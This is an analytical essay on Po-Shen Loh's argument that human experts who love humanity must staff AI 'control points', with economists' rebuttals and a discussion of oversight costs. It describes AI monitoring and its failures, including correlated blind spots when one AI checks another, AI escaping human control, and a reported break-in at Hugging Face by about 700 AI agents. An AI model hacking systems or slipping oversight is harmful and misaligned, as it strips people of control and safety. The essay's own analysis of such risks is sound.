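In the EO interview, Loh's reason for caring about others was that they would then want you on their team. A year later, he gave a reason that has less to do with being wanted. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh argues that somebody has to decide what increasingly capable AI may do, and that the people deciding should love humanity. He published the essay on his website on 19 September 2026, and it also appeared as a guest post on the blog of the prominent mathematician Terence Tao. Loh says he wrote all the prose himself, but that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, designed the page and produced some of the headings and summaries.

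### The mathematicians' letters and two economists

On 8 September, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. The work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *OpenAI用AI破解百年数学难题 25位菲尔兹奖得主联名抗议* (2026). Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They said that solving famous problems had always been a means to understanding, and that mass-producing answers could destroy the conditions new ideas need to develop. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

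Two economists whom Loh knew from his pandemic work objected on 12 September, a week before his essay appeared. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, finds no argument for the medallists' claim that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology. He thinks more depends on how well mathematicians adapt. If filling the gaps in human understanding matters so much, he says, mathematicians are free to give jobs and promotions to people who do it.

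Gans (2026) is less patient in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, arguing that mathematicians chose the prize problems as a benchmark and never barred computers from solving them. Gans adds that nobody published a lament when the reclusive Grigori Perelman solved one in 2002, and that anyone who values the journey can still attempt a solved problem. The comparison with Perelman is weaker than it looks, because he solved only one of the seven problems and left six for others. But Gans has a point that the field's established members are losing control, a verdict Loh quotes.

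Loh treated the objections like a suspected gap in a proof. A proof with a small hole, he writes, "is a poof". If mathematicians defend their own way of life, an economist can tell them to adapt, as weavers and typists had to. Loh therefore looked for a reason to keep mathematicians that would matter to people who have never enjoyed mathematics.

### From the axiom to the control points

Loh asks every profession that wants to remain under human leadership to declare publicly, "We (humans) should help humanity flourish." He calls this an axiom and wants AI companies to adopt it too. He thinks a profession earns its place by serving everyone, so it must be willing to change. He praises a letter from Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, for showing concern for everybody, not only mathematicians. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*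 that 42 fellows and foreign members used the letter to ask the society's president to declare an AI "emergency".

Even a profession that only wanted to protect its fees could easily declare the axiom. Loh asks members to match their actions to their words. Cowen's suggestion gives one way to check whether mathematicians have done this, by seeing whether a department promotes someone for explaining a machine's proof.

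Loh then observes that no intelligent species has ever let a far less capable one control its future. He concludes that people must keep control of AI while they can. Machines may outdo people at particular tasks, just as cars outrun them, but people must still be able to steer.

Software used to be easier to steer because programmers wrote the instructions it followed. If an older program at a waterworks has a line that shuts off the chlorine once it reaches four milligrams per litre, an engineer can read that line and know what will happen. If a frontier AI model runs the plant, its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, which nobody can read that way. Even so, some banks depend on old code that nobody on the staff fully understands, but that code doesn't break into other people's computers on its own. Loh points out that AI already hacks, and mentions the roughly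 700 AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Loh concludes that every control point, from banking to drinking water, needs a human expert in charge. At a waterworks, for example, an engineer's expertise lets her see that a proposed chlorine dose is wrong when the river is flooding. Her concern for the people who drink the water matters when the wrong dose would save money and objecting would annoy her manager. Fear of prosecution might also make her speak up, but only about harms that someone could trace to her.

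This is a better argument for caring than the one about teams. A baker may be content with an assistant who is just useful, but a town needs its water engineer to protect people who will never meet her and can't reward her. Faked caring is also more dangerous here, because a post with power over the water supply would attract people who want power. Loh's argument therefore needs a better way to choose experts than looking into their eyes.

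### Too many posts and too few people

Loh expects a "tsunami of skilled jobs" rather than the job losses people usually fear from AI, because there will be far more control points than people qualified to staff them. He expects unstaffed control points to fail, so either AI companies will slow down to match the number of people who can oversee their systems, or disasters will force them to.

To illustrate the shortage with invented numbers, suppose a country has 20,000 control points and 1,000 experts, each of whom can watch five. That leaves 15,000 points unwatched. To cover them all, the country would need 4,000 experts, or each expert would have to watch 20 points, which would cut the time for each point from 12 minutes an hour to three. If AI spreads and the number of points doubles while the experts are still training, the country would need 8,000 experts.

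The result depends heavily on how many control points one person can watch. If better alarms let each expert safely watch 20, the original thousand experts are enough and there are no new jobs. Loh's conclusion requires the number of control points to grow faster than both the supply of experts and the number each can oversee. That forecast could well prove right, but the axiom doesn't establish any of the three growth rates it depends on.

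Companies could avoid both slowing down and a disaster big enough to stop them. They could leave many posts unfilled and tolerate small failures, especially when other people suffer the consequences. Errors in a thousand households' bank balances, for example, are unlikely to halt the development of AI.

Loh says he has not seen his whole chain of reasoning in one place before. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) is among the closest works that Claude found for him. It presents a theoretical model of an economy in which AI agents do most of the work. The cost of doing a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of checking it stays high because human time is limited. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and checking becomes the scarce resource. The model supports Loh's expectation of a shortage without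 relying on his axiom or any claim about species.

The same model also gives reasons to doubt that the shortage will create jobs, or that people will be able to fill them. People become experts partly by doing routine junior work. If AI takes over that work, fewer people will learn enough to supervise it, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". Senior experts add to the problem when they record what they know in a form that can train their replacements. At the waterworks, the engineer who can recognise a bad dose may have spent ten years taking samples, and nobody will pay a beginner to do that once a sensor does it better. Loh's shortage would then be real and get worse every year, because hardly anyone would be qualified to fill the many vacancies.

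### Who pays, and could AI do the watching?

A role that needs filling becomes a job only if someone pays the salary. Suppose a company pays an expert at its waterworks $100,000 a year, and she prevents a failure that would otherwise have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The failure would do $500 million of damage, and the company would have to pay $20 million of that. On average, she saves society $500,000 a year but the company only $20,000. The company would therefore be $80,000 a year better off without her, even though the town should want her there.

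Catalini and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that companies can gain by deploying AI that nobody has checked, because they keep the profits while other people share the risk. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* (2026), written seven weeks before Loh's essay, the programmer Fernando Borretti predicts more bluntly that companies employing people to understand AI's results will lose out to those that don't.

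If a law made the waterworks pay for all the damage, or buy insurance that covered it, hiring the expert would save it $400,000 a year on average. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules of this kind. Loh's tsunami of jobs therefore depends on governments as well as on professionals who love humanity. A government that required human experts might worry about losing business to countries that didn't.

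A company facing such a law would look for a cheaper watcher, most obviously another AI. Suppose one system makes one harmful mistake in every hundred decisions, and a second system catches nine out of ten of them. If the second catches every kind of mistake equally well, only one decision in a thousand does harm. But if the two systems learned from similar data, the second may miss the same mistakes the first makes. One decision in a hundred would then still do harm, while the company believed the figure was one in a thousand. Catalini and colleagues warn about this sort of false confidence.

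Human watchers also have blind spots and get bored. An engineer who has approved 400 correct doses in a row may not check the next one carefully. If an AI watcher from a different source made fewer mistakes than she does, insisting on a human would lead to deaths, and someone who cared about the town might vote to replace her. Loh could reply that letting one AI supervise another gives away the control he wants people to keep. That is a good reason for people to make the final decisions about what the systems are for, but it doesn't require a person to approve every dose.

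### Does "zero examples" count against the plan?

Loh's observation about species is weak evidence because humans are the only known species so far ahead of all the others. The comparison is also imperfect because companies choose how to train AI, and chimpanzees had no such influence over how humans evolved. Still, one case where the less capable side fared badly is enough to justify caution when the stakes are this high.

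The bigger difficulty is that the observation also counts against keeping people in charge. If a vastly more capable AI would never leave its future in human hands, the engineer at the waterworks can't keep control by caring about humanity, unless her case is the first exception in history. Loh's plan makes sense only while AI is close enough to human ability for experts to understand and stop it, so the slowdown has to come before AI pulls far ahead. A slowdown forced by disasters is a poor substitute, because it works only if the early disasters are small enough to recover from.

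Loh quotes one possible exception from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in his Nobel interview that the only good example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. The baby knows nothing about nutrition and can't force its mother to help, but she gets up at three in the morning because she cares about it and wants it to be well. For people to live safely alongside AI far more capable than they are, whether the AI cares about them may matter more than whether its supervisors do.

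Loh wants people to do all they can to align AI with humanity's interests, but he prefers to keep people in control as well. He asks whether readers would trust their future to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or to AUTO, the autopilot in *WALL-E* that won't let the passengers go home. Human supervision is most useful while people can still stop AI. After that, safety depends more on the AI's own motives.

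### Whose flourishing?

Some people have called Loh a "speciesist" for being too human-centric. The word, which the philosopher Peter Singer made famous, describes someone who gives a being's interests less weight merely because it belongs to another species. In a note to the essay, Loh responds by asking people who advance technology to say clearly whether they would consider it a catastrophe for machines to replace humanity, even if those machines flew around the universe with screens showing simulations of people who had "uploaded themselves".

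It is a fair question to ask anyone building such machines, but it doesn't answer the charge, since a critic can say yes and still think that Loh gives too little weight to animals or to any AI that can suffer. A better reply would be that people can follow the axiom and help humanity flourish without believing that nothing else matters, just as a parent can put her own children first without being cruel to the neighbours'. People can also object to losing control of their own future without ranking humans above other beings. The charge would be stronger if an AI could suffer and the person at the control point had to decide whether to switch it off, because under the axiom alone she would consider only the people affected.

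Loh names Francis Su, who wrote *Mathematics for Human Flourishing*, as a mathematician who already works from this idea. He also links to a later post in which Su bases his argument on flourishing. Su's title, *Love of Humanity Is Not Enough*, would also serve as a warning about the axiom. The devoted grandfather from the fractions example loves humanity but should not be allowed to handle the chlorine, and Loh allows for this by requiring expertise.

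But even experts who want humanity to flourish will disagree. In a drought, one may want the AI to send water to the farms that feed the country, and another to the city where people are thirsty now. Choosing between them takes a vote, a court or a regulator, and the losing side will need a way to object.

### What mathematicians would be for

Loh applies his argument to his own profession, mathematics, by supposing that AI does all of it better, from pure mathematics to its applications. He says that "humans are optional" in that case without the axiom, but that accepting it means people committed to humanity must steer research, and that they need a mathematical community to train them and check their judgement.

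Borretti had already dismissed the hope that people would direct AI's research. He expects AI to become better than people at choosing problems, so that a person who sets the direction will get worse results than one who only pays for the computing. He may be right if results are judged by the quality of the theorems. But Loh wants people to steer because excellent mathematics can still do harm. For example, a fast way to factor very large numbers would be a great discovery, but it would also expose much of the world's encrypted traffic. Someone who understood it would have to decide whom to warn before publication.

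That is a reason to keep number theorists, but it's harder to say what disaster a specialist in very large infinite sets would prevent. Loh could reply that nobody knows in advance which subjects will matter. In 1940 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory, and it now protects military communications. This justifies keeping some people in every branch of mathematics, though perhaps far fewer than today.

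Loh cites Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, as reaching a similar conclusion from a different premise. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a machine that proves theorems, explains them beautifully and asks deeper questions than people do. Even this machine would not by itself make anyone understand its answers. If people value human understanding, he argues, the coming flood of new mathematics will make mathematicians more needed than ever.

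If AI were perfectly safe, Litt's argument would still hold, but Loh's would lose most of its force because nobody would need to guard the control points. Loh's argument does, however, apply to the waterworks, where residents want clean water and few care whether the chemistry gives anyone insight. Litt also warns mathematicians against retreating to whatever AI currently does badly, since AI improves faster than universities change. Loh made this kind of retreat in 2023 when he advised relying on invention.

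Under both arguments, mathematicians still need someone to fund them, and their own institutions have not always paid for what they now say they value. In a response published by Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding. But he points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. He says it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for being good at producing it.

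### After the Riemann hypothesis

Two months after the essay, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Loh told Yicai Global, in the interview published on 27 November, that he was not surprised. Once AI had reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad, he thought it was only a matter of time before it solved harder research problems. He downloaded the proof at once but didn't read it line by line. He believed it was correct because other mathematicians had run so many calculations to check it.

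This was a sensible way to treat the proof, and it complicates his essay. Lean, which checked each step, is conventional software that follows rules people wrote and can inspect. It can check a proof because mathematicians agree on exactly what counts as a valid step. People don't agree that precisely on what makes a bank's lending fair or a city's water plan wise, so control points like those will need human judgement for longer. In mathematics, the job of the expert at the control point is less about checking whether a result is true and more about deciding what people should use it for.

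Loh also told Yicai Global that mathematics, like every other sector, must now justify its existence and show what value its skills can create for other people. He added that educators must rethink what they train talented people for, because AI competes with anyone who is merely good at standard tasks. He says many mathematicians dislike the idea of spending their days asking an AI questions, because they may lose the joy of exploring the subject themselves. He recognises that loss, but by his standard it is not a reason for other people to pay their salaries.
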